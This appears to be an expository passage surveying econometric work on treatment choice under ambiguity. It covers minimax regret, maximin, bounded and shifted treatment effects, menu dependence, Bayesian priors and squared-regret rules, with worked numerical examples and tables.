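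The averaging rule is optimal for any smooth prior over the study effects, and the choice of prior stops mattering in large samples. Apart from ties, any rule that behaves differently in large samples does worse where it differs, as the shortcut does when two limits coincide. The loss is on the order of a standard error, so it shrinks as the studies get larger. In the invented example, the two treatments' average maximum regrets differ by less than 0.01.

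This criterion averages over the study effects and takes the worst case only over what the data can't reveal, after the data are in and the choice is made. Finite-sample minimax regret instead takes the worst case over the study effects and the planner's own effect together, before the planner has any data. Averaging over the study effects suits a planner who is willing to put a prior only on things that evidence can correct. Opocher mentions a similar blend of minimax and Bayesian methods, in which the planner updates the worst case after seeing the data, as a possible answer to the complaint that worst cases are often implausible.

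The two criteria can lead to different choices. If there is a single study, and its effect may differ from the target effect by up to k, the interval is symmetric around the study's effect. The averaging rule therefore follows the sign of the estimate however large k is, but under the finite-sample criterion, hedging is optimal once k exceeds 1.25 standard errors.

The reason is that the opponent moves at different times in the two games. In the finite-sample game, the opponent must choose an effect before seeing the result of the lottery between A and B, so the lottery protects the planner. In Christensen and colleagues' version, the opponent chooses after the lottery, so it gives no protection. Their planner also can't divide the population in the treatment problem and must treat everybody or nobody.

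The averaging rule is widely applicable, however, because the planner needs only a formula or a computer program for the maximum regret of each option. Christensen and colleagues also apply it to a seller choosing among new prices, when past purchases give only bounds on what customers would buy at those prices.

### When effects differ between people

Kitagawa and Tetenov's empirical welfare maximisation, which picks the best rule from a list, needs data that identify the treatment effects. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) extends it to cases where the data only put bounds on the effects. D'Adamo assumes that the average effect among people with traits x can be anywhere between the bounds L(x) and U(x), whatever the effects for others. The planner can then work out the worst case separately for each kind of person.

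Each criterion becomes a score for each person, and the planner picks the rule with the highest total score among the people it treats. For minimax regret, the score is the most that could be lost by not treating someone minus the most that could be lost by treating them:

regret score = U(x), or 0 if U(x) is negative, + L(x), or 0 if L(x) is positive

Regret here is measured as Stoye does it, against the best rule of any kind and not just the best on the list.

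Maximin has two versions. A planner who maximises the lowest possible gain from treatment uses L(x) as the score. A planner who maximises the lowest possible welfare uses the lowest possible average outcome under B minus the lowest possible average outcome under A. In the trial with 20% dropout, the second planner adopts B, but the first refuses it because the lowest possible gain is −0.08. The two versions agree when the planner knows the average outcome under A.

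The list of rules also matters. Suppose there are three equally common income groups and the list contains only rules that treat everyone below some income.

| Income | Possible effects | Regret score | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.10 to +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Middle | +0.02 to +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| High | −0.15 to +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

A minimax-regret planner treats people with low and middle incomes, for a total score of +0.06. The low-income group has a negative score, but every rule on the list that treats the middle-income group also treats the low-income group. A planner who maximises the lowest gain treats nobody, although the middle-income group would certainly benefit.

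#### Correcting for estimated limits

The planner has to estimate L(x) and U(x) from forecasts of people's outcomes and of their chances of getting each treatment, and errors in these forecasts carry over into the scores. D'Adamo reduces this effect in two ways. The planner adjusts each score using the gaps between forecasts and recorded data, so that small forecasting errors largely cancel (statisticians call such a score Neyman-orthogonal). The planner also makes each person's forecasts with a model fitted to other people's data, so that the forecasts can't fit that person's own chance variation.

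The cancellation fails at kinks, where one limit overtakes another or an end of the interval crosses zero. If forecasts are off by about e, the planner can pick the wrong limit only for people whose two limits are within about e of each other, and each mistake changes the score by at most about e. When people are spread out smoothly, the share that close to a kink is proportional to e, so the total effect is proportional to e² and negligible. When many people are exactly at a kink, the total effect is proportional to e. D'Adamo's guarantees therefore depend on how many people are close to a kink.

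D'Adamo applied the method to the American job-training experiment, with rules based on education and previous earnings. Kitagawa and Tetenov had studied whom to offer training, whereas D'Adamo studies who should take part. The experiment only bounds the effect of taking part, because not everyone who was offered training took it. Both maximin planners train nobody, while the rules in Tetenov's slides train most applicants.

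That result depends heavily on the maximin criterion. Suppose a third of the people offered training decline it, and nobody without an offer takes part. The lowest possible average under universal training is then calculated as if that third would earn nothing. A maximin planner would train people only if average earnings among those who took part were at least about 50% higher than average earnings without training.

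### When outcomes shift between the trial and the target

A trial that identifies the effects perfectly may still mislead if outcomes change before the planner acts. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, let the target population be any population within a distance ε of the trial's. When people's traits stay the same, the distance is the smallest average change in outcomes that would turn one population into the other. The average treatment effect can then differ between the two populations by up to ε, so ε plays the same role as k.

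Their planner picks the rule with the highest worst-case welfare. If outcomes have no lower limit, the opponent does best to lower the outcomes under A of people whom the rule leaves on A, and the outcomes under B of people whom it gives B, by ε in each case. Therefore

worst-case welfare = welfare in the trial population − ε

for every rule. The deduction is always the same, so the ranking of the rules doesn't change, and the planner can ignore the shift. If outcomes do have a floor, worst-case welfare can't fall below it. Two rules may then tie, but they can't swap places.

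An exception is a planner who measures each rule by its gain over treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a gain of zero, while every other rule loses ε, so a rule needs a gain of more than ε in the trial to do better.

Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, measures shifts in outcomes in the same way but limits them separately for each kind of person. The planner knows how common each kind is in the target population. The ranking again stays the same if outcomes have no floor. With a floor, the rule that looks best without a shift remains a best choice if the list includes the rule that is best for every kind of person, or if every average outcome is far enough above the floor. Otherwise the ranking can change.

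In Kido's example, outcomes can't be negative and each group's average can fall by up to 1. One rule treats only men and the other only women.

| | Average if treated | Average if untreated | Worst case if treated | Worst case if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If 60% of people are men, treating men yields 0.86 and treating women yields 0.84. In the worst case, men end up at zero under either rule, so only the women's outcomes matter, and treating women yields more (0.20 versus 0.16). Under Adjaho and Christensen's description, the opponent has a single limit for the whole population and could use whatever remains after men's outcomes reach zero to lower women's outcomes.

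Kido also considers Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of outcomes change, regardless of how far the outcomes move. If outcomes are normally distributed, each treatment's average falls in the worst case by an amount proportional to its standard deviation, so treatments with more variable results lose more. Suppose the fall is 0.2 standard deviations. If B averages 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and A averages 8 with a standard deviation of 5, B falls to 6 and A falls to 7, so A overtakes B.

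Kido tested the approach by using a welfare-to-work trial in San Diego to choose rules for Arkansas, then using a trial there to estimate how well they would have worked. Estimated earnings were at least as high with the robust rules as with the ordinary one for all ten positive limits on the shift, and Kido reports a significant difference at one limit. A planner without outcome data from Arkansas couldn't have known which limit to pick.

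### When people's traits shift too

Adjaho and Christensen find that if traits can also change, the ranking may change even without a floor, because the opponent can now push people across a rule's cutoff. Suppose a rule assigns training to firms with profits below 3,034 shillings, and a firm earning 3,000 would gain 700 from training. If the opponent raises its profits by 34 shillings, the firm becomes ineligible and loses that gain. Cutoffs are therefore fragile when people with large effects, good or bad, are close to them.

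Adjaho and Christensen tested this on a business-training experiment with 2,009 Kenyan firms run by women, where training raised average profits by about 157 shillings. Empirical welfare maximisation selects the 98% of firms with earlier profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings for training. With ε = 25, the rule's worst-case welfare is more than 100 shillings below its welfare in the trial.

The exact figure depends on how much the effect varies among firms with the same profits. A trial can't measure this variation, for the same reason it can't measure how many patients a treatment harms. The loss of 100 shillings is based on the most favourable assumption, that training doesn't change the ranking of firms with similar starting points. Under the least favourable assumption, worst-case welfare falls much faster.

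Training every firm loses only ε because it involves no cutoff. Profits of untrained firms drifted by about 13 shillings a year, which suggests an ε of about 50 shillings for a planner acting four years after the experiment. Training every firm would still raise average profits by at least 107 shillings, and it would add only 2% of firms to the programme.

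## Is average regret the right yardstick?

The guarantees in the previous sections all concern maximum regret. Critics have objected to its use of the best available treatment as the benchmark, its averaging over samples, and its focus on the worst state.

### A treatment that nobody would choose

Suppose a planner can choose between treatments a and b, and then a third treatment, c, becomes available. Welfare depends on which of two states is true.

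| | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Maximum regret without c | Maximum regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| c | −20 | 14 | | 26 |

Without c, the minimax-regret planner chooses b. Treatment c is so bad in state 1 that the planner would never assign it to anyone. But adding c raises the best possible welfare in state 2 from 10 to 14, so b's regret there rises from 5 to 9, and the planner switches to a. If the planner can divide the population, adding c raises the share who get a from 45% to 82%.

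Decision theorists call this menu dependence, and Chernoff objected to it in 1954. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in one state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option that is far better in that state and very bad in another. Each old option then has its largest regret in the state where the new option is far better, and the old option that does best there has the smallest regret. An interested party could exploit this by proposing an option that nobody intends to use.

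According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), however, adding an option can change a minimax-regret choice only if that option is strictly best in some state. A planner who minimizes maximum regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers move towards a product because a clearly inferior version of it appears beside it.

Menu dependence also matters less for the empirical success rule than for the criterion that justifies it. If a trial has five arms of equal size and the planner drops one that didn't have the highest average, the rule still picks the same treatment. Menu dependence becomes a problem when the planner relies on bounds. Two health services with the same evidence on two drugs could then divide their patients differently because only one has access to a third drug, even if that service gives it to nobody.

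### What regret gives up, and what it keeps

A planner without a prior has to accept a decision rule with some undesirable property. Under maximin, the choice can depend on people whose treatment the planner doesn't control. Suppose another service treats half the population, and its patients' welfare is 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 whatever the planner does. Average welfare across the whole population is then 5 in both states if the planner chooses a, and 8 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2 if the planner chooses b. A maximin planner who would have chosen b for the whole population now chooses a. A minimax-regret planner still chooses b. The other service's patients add the same amount to both options in each state, so they cancel out of the regrets, which are all halved because the planner treats only half the population.

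The maximin planner here violates independence, the principle that mixing every option with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change the choice.

| Planner | Unaffected by options nobody chooses | Unaffected by outcomes the planner doesn't control | Needs a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | No |

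No planner can have the best entry in every column. As *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) recounts, Anscombe and Aumann showed that someone whose choices satisfy independence, menu independence and a few less controversial axioms behaves like a Bayesian. Gilboa and Schmeidler required independence only for mixtures with an option whose value is the same in every state, and arrived at a form of maximin. Stoye let choices depend on the menu and arrived at a form of minimax regret.

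*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi 2008) gives axioms for a wider class of regret-averse choice, with minimax regret as a special case. Stoye (2011) derives the Bayesian, maximin and minimax-regret criteria within a single framework, so a planner can compare what each requires. A regret minimiser's ranking of the options can change with the menu, so a theorist has to describe what they would choose from each possible menu. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three of four actions, but removing one of the three leaves a clear favourite between the other two.

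Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead treats menu dependence as evidence that someone perceives ambiguity. In the example with a, b and c, a planner who gives state 1 a probability p prefers a to b whenever p is below 5/11, whether or not c is available. Only a planner who can't settle on p has a reason to let c affect that choice.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, defends regret more bluntly, arguing that a prescription should help decision makers with the choice they actually face. A farmer deciding between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good harvest, and gains nothing from being consistent with what they would have done if soy had been unavailable. Manski notes that Chernoff offered only an intuition and never claimed that minimax-regret decisions lead to lower welfare. He thinks the only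 requirement compelling enough for everybody is to avoid options that another option beats or matches in every state, plus a similar condition when probabilities are known.

This is a good answer when the menu is given, as it is for the farmer. It is less convincing when people disagree about what is on the menu. Whether a drug counts as available may depend on a price negotiation or a pending licence, and a planner would struggle to explain to patients why the outcome changed how they were divided between two other drugs.

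### Should the planner have a prior anyway?

Many Bayesians would say that the planner should simply form a prior and maximise expected welfare. In a sound trial this often leads to the same decision. If the estimated effect is normally distributed, the empirical success rule is the Bayes choice for every prior that is symmetric around zero. Suppose B leads by x. That lead is more likely if the true effect is +τ than if it is −τ, by a factor of

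exp(2τx/σ²)

The planner initially thought +τ and −τ equally likely, so +τ is now more likely. Since this is true for every size of effect, the average effect after seeing the data is positive.

A prior centred away from zero moves the cutoff, as it did for the sceptical planner earlier. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation v, the planner adopts B when its lead exceeds −mσ²/v². Suppose the planner expects B to be 2 points worse, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 patients per arm, σ is about 7 points and B must lead by about 4 points. With 10,000 per arm, B must lead by only 0.04 points. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) note in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* that in large samples the Bayes and minimax rules for average regret are both the empirical success rule.

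When the arms differ in size, a planner with a prior can disagree with the empirical success rule. In the earlier trial, 6 of 10 patients recovered on the first treatment and 55 of 100 on the second. A planner whose prior for each treatment is equivalent to 40 earlier patients, half of whom recovered, estimates the recovery rates at 26/50 = 52% and 75/140 = 54% and chooses the second treatment, while the empirical success rule selects the first.

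Manski and Tetenov accept that the Bayesian approach is compelling for a planner with a credible prior. But they say Bayesians have struggled to explain how to choose a prior, and they take the long controversy over this as a sign that many planners don't have a credible one.

Savage's theorem doesn't supply a prior either, according to Manski's 2008 paper. It shows that if a person already knows how they would choose from every possible menu, and those choices satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility. It therefore doesn't apply to a planner who doesn't yet know what to choose. A Bayesian might reply that thinking through hypothetical choices helps people discover what they believe. Manski takes no position on this, but points out that his planner is uncertain about the world, not about their own mind.

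The dispute makes little practical difference in a large, sound trial. It matters in small trials, and it persists at any sample size when the data only bound the treatment effect.

### Worst cases that nobody believes

A minimax-regret planner doesn't avoid priors entirely. Minimax-regret rules come from a game in which an opponent chooses the state at random, and the planner's best reply is also the Bayes choice for a planner who takes the opponent's probabilities as a prior. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, suggest using this as a test, by updating the opponent's prior on the data and asking whether anyone could believe the result.

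The vote-counting rule fails badly when 550 of 1,000 people succeed on one treatment and 99 of 100 on the other. Lim and Park show that under every prior that could support the rule in a trial of this size, the treatments differ by exactly 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2. A planner who follows the rule therefore gives everyone the worse-looking treatment based on beliefs that the results have almost ruled out.

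Their other example has two studies, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the planner's own population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study and by up to 1 from the effect in the second. The minimax-regret planner uses only the second study, the closer one. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the planner rejects the policy. Yet even after subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between populations, the first study implies an effect of about 1. Rejection is the right choice only if the effect in the planner's population is zero or negative. In that case the first study's true effect is at most 2, and its estimate is at least three standard errors too high.

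The empirical success rule with equal arms does much better on this test. Every symmetric prior supports it, including quite reasonable ones. One of these priors puts all its probability on effects of exactly 0.75 standard errors in one direction or the other, which nobody believes, but a planner who rejects that prior has no reason to change the decision.

A planner can also rule out implausible states before the trial. In Manski's account, the state space is the planner's own list of what could be true, so it should not include a worst state that the planner finds absurd. Suppose the trial has 100 patients per arm and neither treatment can be more than 2 percentage points better than the other. The empirical success rule is still minimax-regret, since the least favorable prior now puts equal probability on differences of +2 and −2 points, but its maximum regret falls from 0.012 to about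 0.008.

If the limits are lopsided, the rule changes. Suppose B can be at most 2 points worse but might be much better. Wrongly rejecting B can then do more harm than wrongly adopting it, and the planner balances the two by adopting B unless it trails by more than about 1.3 points in the trial. Maximum regret falls to about 0.009. The planner needs to justify such limits without relying on the trial's result, because anyone can find a reason to exclude the states that make their preferred treatment look bad.

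#### A guarantee for the data at hand

Lim and Park formalise the remedy that Opocher mentions, which is to update the worst case after seeing the data. For each possible result, their planner specifies a set of states to consider, such as a confidence region, and minimises the largest regret within it. The planner also needs beliefs about which results are likely, but not a prior over the states. Such a planner never wants to abandon the rule after seeing the results.

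Suppose B leads by 3 points in a trial with 100 patients per arm. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −11 to +17 points. If the planner gives B to everybody, the loss is at most 11 points for any effect in the interval. Under the formula U/(U − L), 61% of patients get B and the limit falls to 6.6 points. In at least 95% of trials, the interval contains the true effect, so the limit computed from it holds. Lim and Park name Andrews and Chen (2025) among recent work on decisions of this kind, which pair a recommendation with a guarantee on its loss. Maximum regret provides no such guarantee, because it averages over trials that never took place.

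Planners who divide the population accept a higher maximum regret in exchange for the guarantee. With a 95% interval, they divide patients after every result that isn't statistically significant. By the bell-curve calculation, this rule's maximum regret is about 0.27σ, compared with 0.17σ for the empirical success rule. A 99% interval would be wider and would bring the division closer to an even split.

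None of this affects a planner who treats everyone alike. Because the interval is symmetric around the estimate, that planner does best to adopt B whenever B is estimated to be better, at any confidence level. This is the empirical success rule, and the planner can report the limit on the loss alongside the decision.

### When one patient changes everything

Averaging over samples hides how much the result of a single trial depends on luck. Kitagawa and colleagues imagine a treatment whose outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure, compared with a status quo worth 0. After 100 successes and 99 failures, a planner who follows the empirical success rule treats everyone. If one success had been a failure, the planner would treat no one.

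They propose minimising the average of squared regret, which equals

(average regret)² + variance of regret across samples

so that a planner who cares about it also dislikes depending on luck. Squaring changes the best choice after any given result. Suppose the effect is equally large in either direction, and the planner gives B a probability p of being better and a share d of the population. Average regret is then proportional to

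p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d

which is a straight line in d, so the best choice is everyone or no one. Average squared regret is proportional to

p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d²

which is lowest at d = p. The planner matches the share treated to the probability that the treatment is better.

The opponent in this game does best to toss a coin between effects of +1.23σ and −1.23σ. If t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, updating on the data gives

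d = exp(2.46t)/(exp(2.46t) + 1)

which is the minimax rule for squared regret. It treats 54% of people after 100 successes and 99 failures, and 46% if one success becomes a failure. Kitagawa and colleagues also work out the Bayes rule for a planner with a flat prior, under which every effect is equally likely.

| B's lead, in standard errors | Share given B, minimax rule for squared regret | Share given B, flat prior and squared regret | Share given B, empirical success rule |
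|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.84 | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| 1.64 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2.33 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 100% |

The share of people given the treatment that looks better never reaches 100%, but it comes very close after a strong result. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that researchers could report this share as a measure of the strength of the evidence, even if nobody uses it to divide a population between treatments.

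Under squared regret, a planner who treats everyone or no one can often do better in every state by hedging slightly. Suppose the planner errs with probability e, and consider giving a small share λ of people the treatment that lost. Average squared regret, in units of τ², changes from e to

e(1 − λ)² + (1 − e)λ² = e − 2eλ + λ²

which is lower whenever λ is less than 2e. If no effect can exceed two standard errors, e is always at least 2.3%, so giving 2% of people the losing treatment lowers squared regret in every state where the treatments differ. But it also raises average regret in every one of those states, because people get the worse treatment more often. The two yardsticks rank these rules in opposite order everywhere, and no trial could show which ranking is right.

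#### How much luck costs

One patient can reverse a decision under any rule with a cutoff, and when a trial is that close, the evidence gives little reason to expect a large loss from either choice. This sensitivity is therefore not a strong objection in itself. The harm from chance results is clearer when the true effect is moderate. The next table applies the bell-curve calculation to trials with 100 patients per arm and recovery rates near one half.

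| | Empirical success rule | Minimax rule for squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum average regret, in recoveries per hundred patients | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Loss reached in the unluckiest tenth of trials, in the worst state for this measure | 9.1 | 4.7 |

A planner who divides the population between treatments therefore accepts a worst-case average loss about a quarter higher in exchange for roughly halving the damage from an unlucky trial. A health service that makes hundreds of decisions a year has little reason to make this trade, because its good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. The trade is more attractive for a government making one large decision that it can't easily reverse.

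Unlike average regret, squared regret also gives a reason to divide the population. In the x-pox example, it favours splitting the drugs over tossing one coin for everybody, since losing half the community for certain counts as 0.25 and an even chance of losing everyone counts as 0.5. But raising regret to any other power above 1 would penalise large losses disproportionately too, and Hayashi's axioms for regret aversion allow all such powers.

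### Squared regret when the study may be biased

Kitagawa and colleagues also apply squared regret to Stoye's problem, in which the target effect can differ from the study's effect by up to k. The rule is still logistic, but a smaller number replaces 1.23, and that number falls as k grows relative to σ. If B leads by two standard errors, the planner gives B to about 99% of people when k is zero, 95% when k equals σ, and 69% when k is five times σ.

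Under average regret, the planner ignores the possible bias until k reaches 1.25σ. Under squared regret, the planner responds to any possible bias, however small, and setting the study's effect to zero is never the opponent's best choice, however large k is. Moving the effect slightly away from zero raises the possible loss in proportion to the move, but makes the better treatment easier to detect only in proportion to the square of the move, so the opponent gains from a small enough move.

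The two criteria differ little when the bias could be large. When k is five times σ, a planner using Stoye's formula for average regret gives B to about 70% of people after the same lead. The criteria differ more in a study with little bias, where a planner using average regret would treat everyone.

### Planners who care about more than the average outcome

Manski and Tetenov (2007) studied another kind of caution. As Kitagawa and colleagues describe it, the planner's welfare is a concave function of the success rate, so each extra success counts for less when there are already many, and the planner averages regret in the usual way. Like a planner who squares regret, this one may divide the population between treatments, but the two are averse to different things.

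Suppose that in one state A cures 10% of patients and B cures 20%, and in another A cures 80% and B cures 70%. The wrong choice lowers the cure rate by 10 points in either state, so squared regret treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A planner whose welfare is the logarithm of the cure rate loses 0.69 by choosing A in the first state and only 0.13 by choosing B in the second, so leans towards B. Concave welfare like this suits a planner who worries about disasters, whatever their cause, while squared regret suits one who worries about making a large mistake.

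Minimax regret works poorly for planners who care about a quantile, such as median income. When both treatments are unknown, as in the example of the median cure, all rules have the same maximum regret. Guggenberger and colleagues find that knowing the status quo can make the problem worse. If outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the known quantile under the status quo is above one half, the only minimax-regret rule is never to adopt the new treatment, whatever the data. If it is below one half, always adopting is optimal.

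Suppose the median under the status quo is 0.6. A planner who never adopts the new treatment can lose at most 0.4, which happens if the new treatment's median is 1. Any rule that sometimes adopts it, however rarely, loses 0.6 in some state, because a quantile can jump when a probability changes only slightly. A tiny chance of the wrong treatment can therefore move the median from 0.6 to 0.

Part of the problem comes from how Guggenberger and colleagues combine the sources of chance. They take the median over all of them at once, including which sample the planner draws. They also describe an alternative, which is to take the median outcome for each sample and then average over samples. A rare unlucky sample then has only a small effect on regret, as it does when the planner cares about average outcomes. This alternative would not suit a planner who worries about the unlucky samples themselves.
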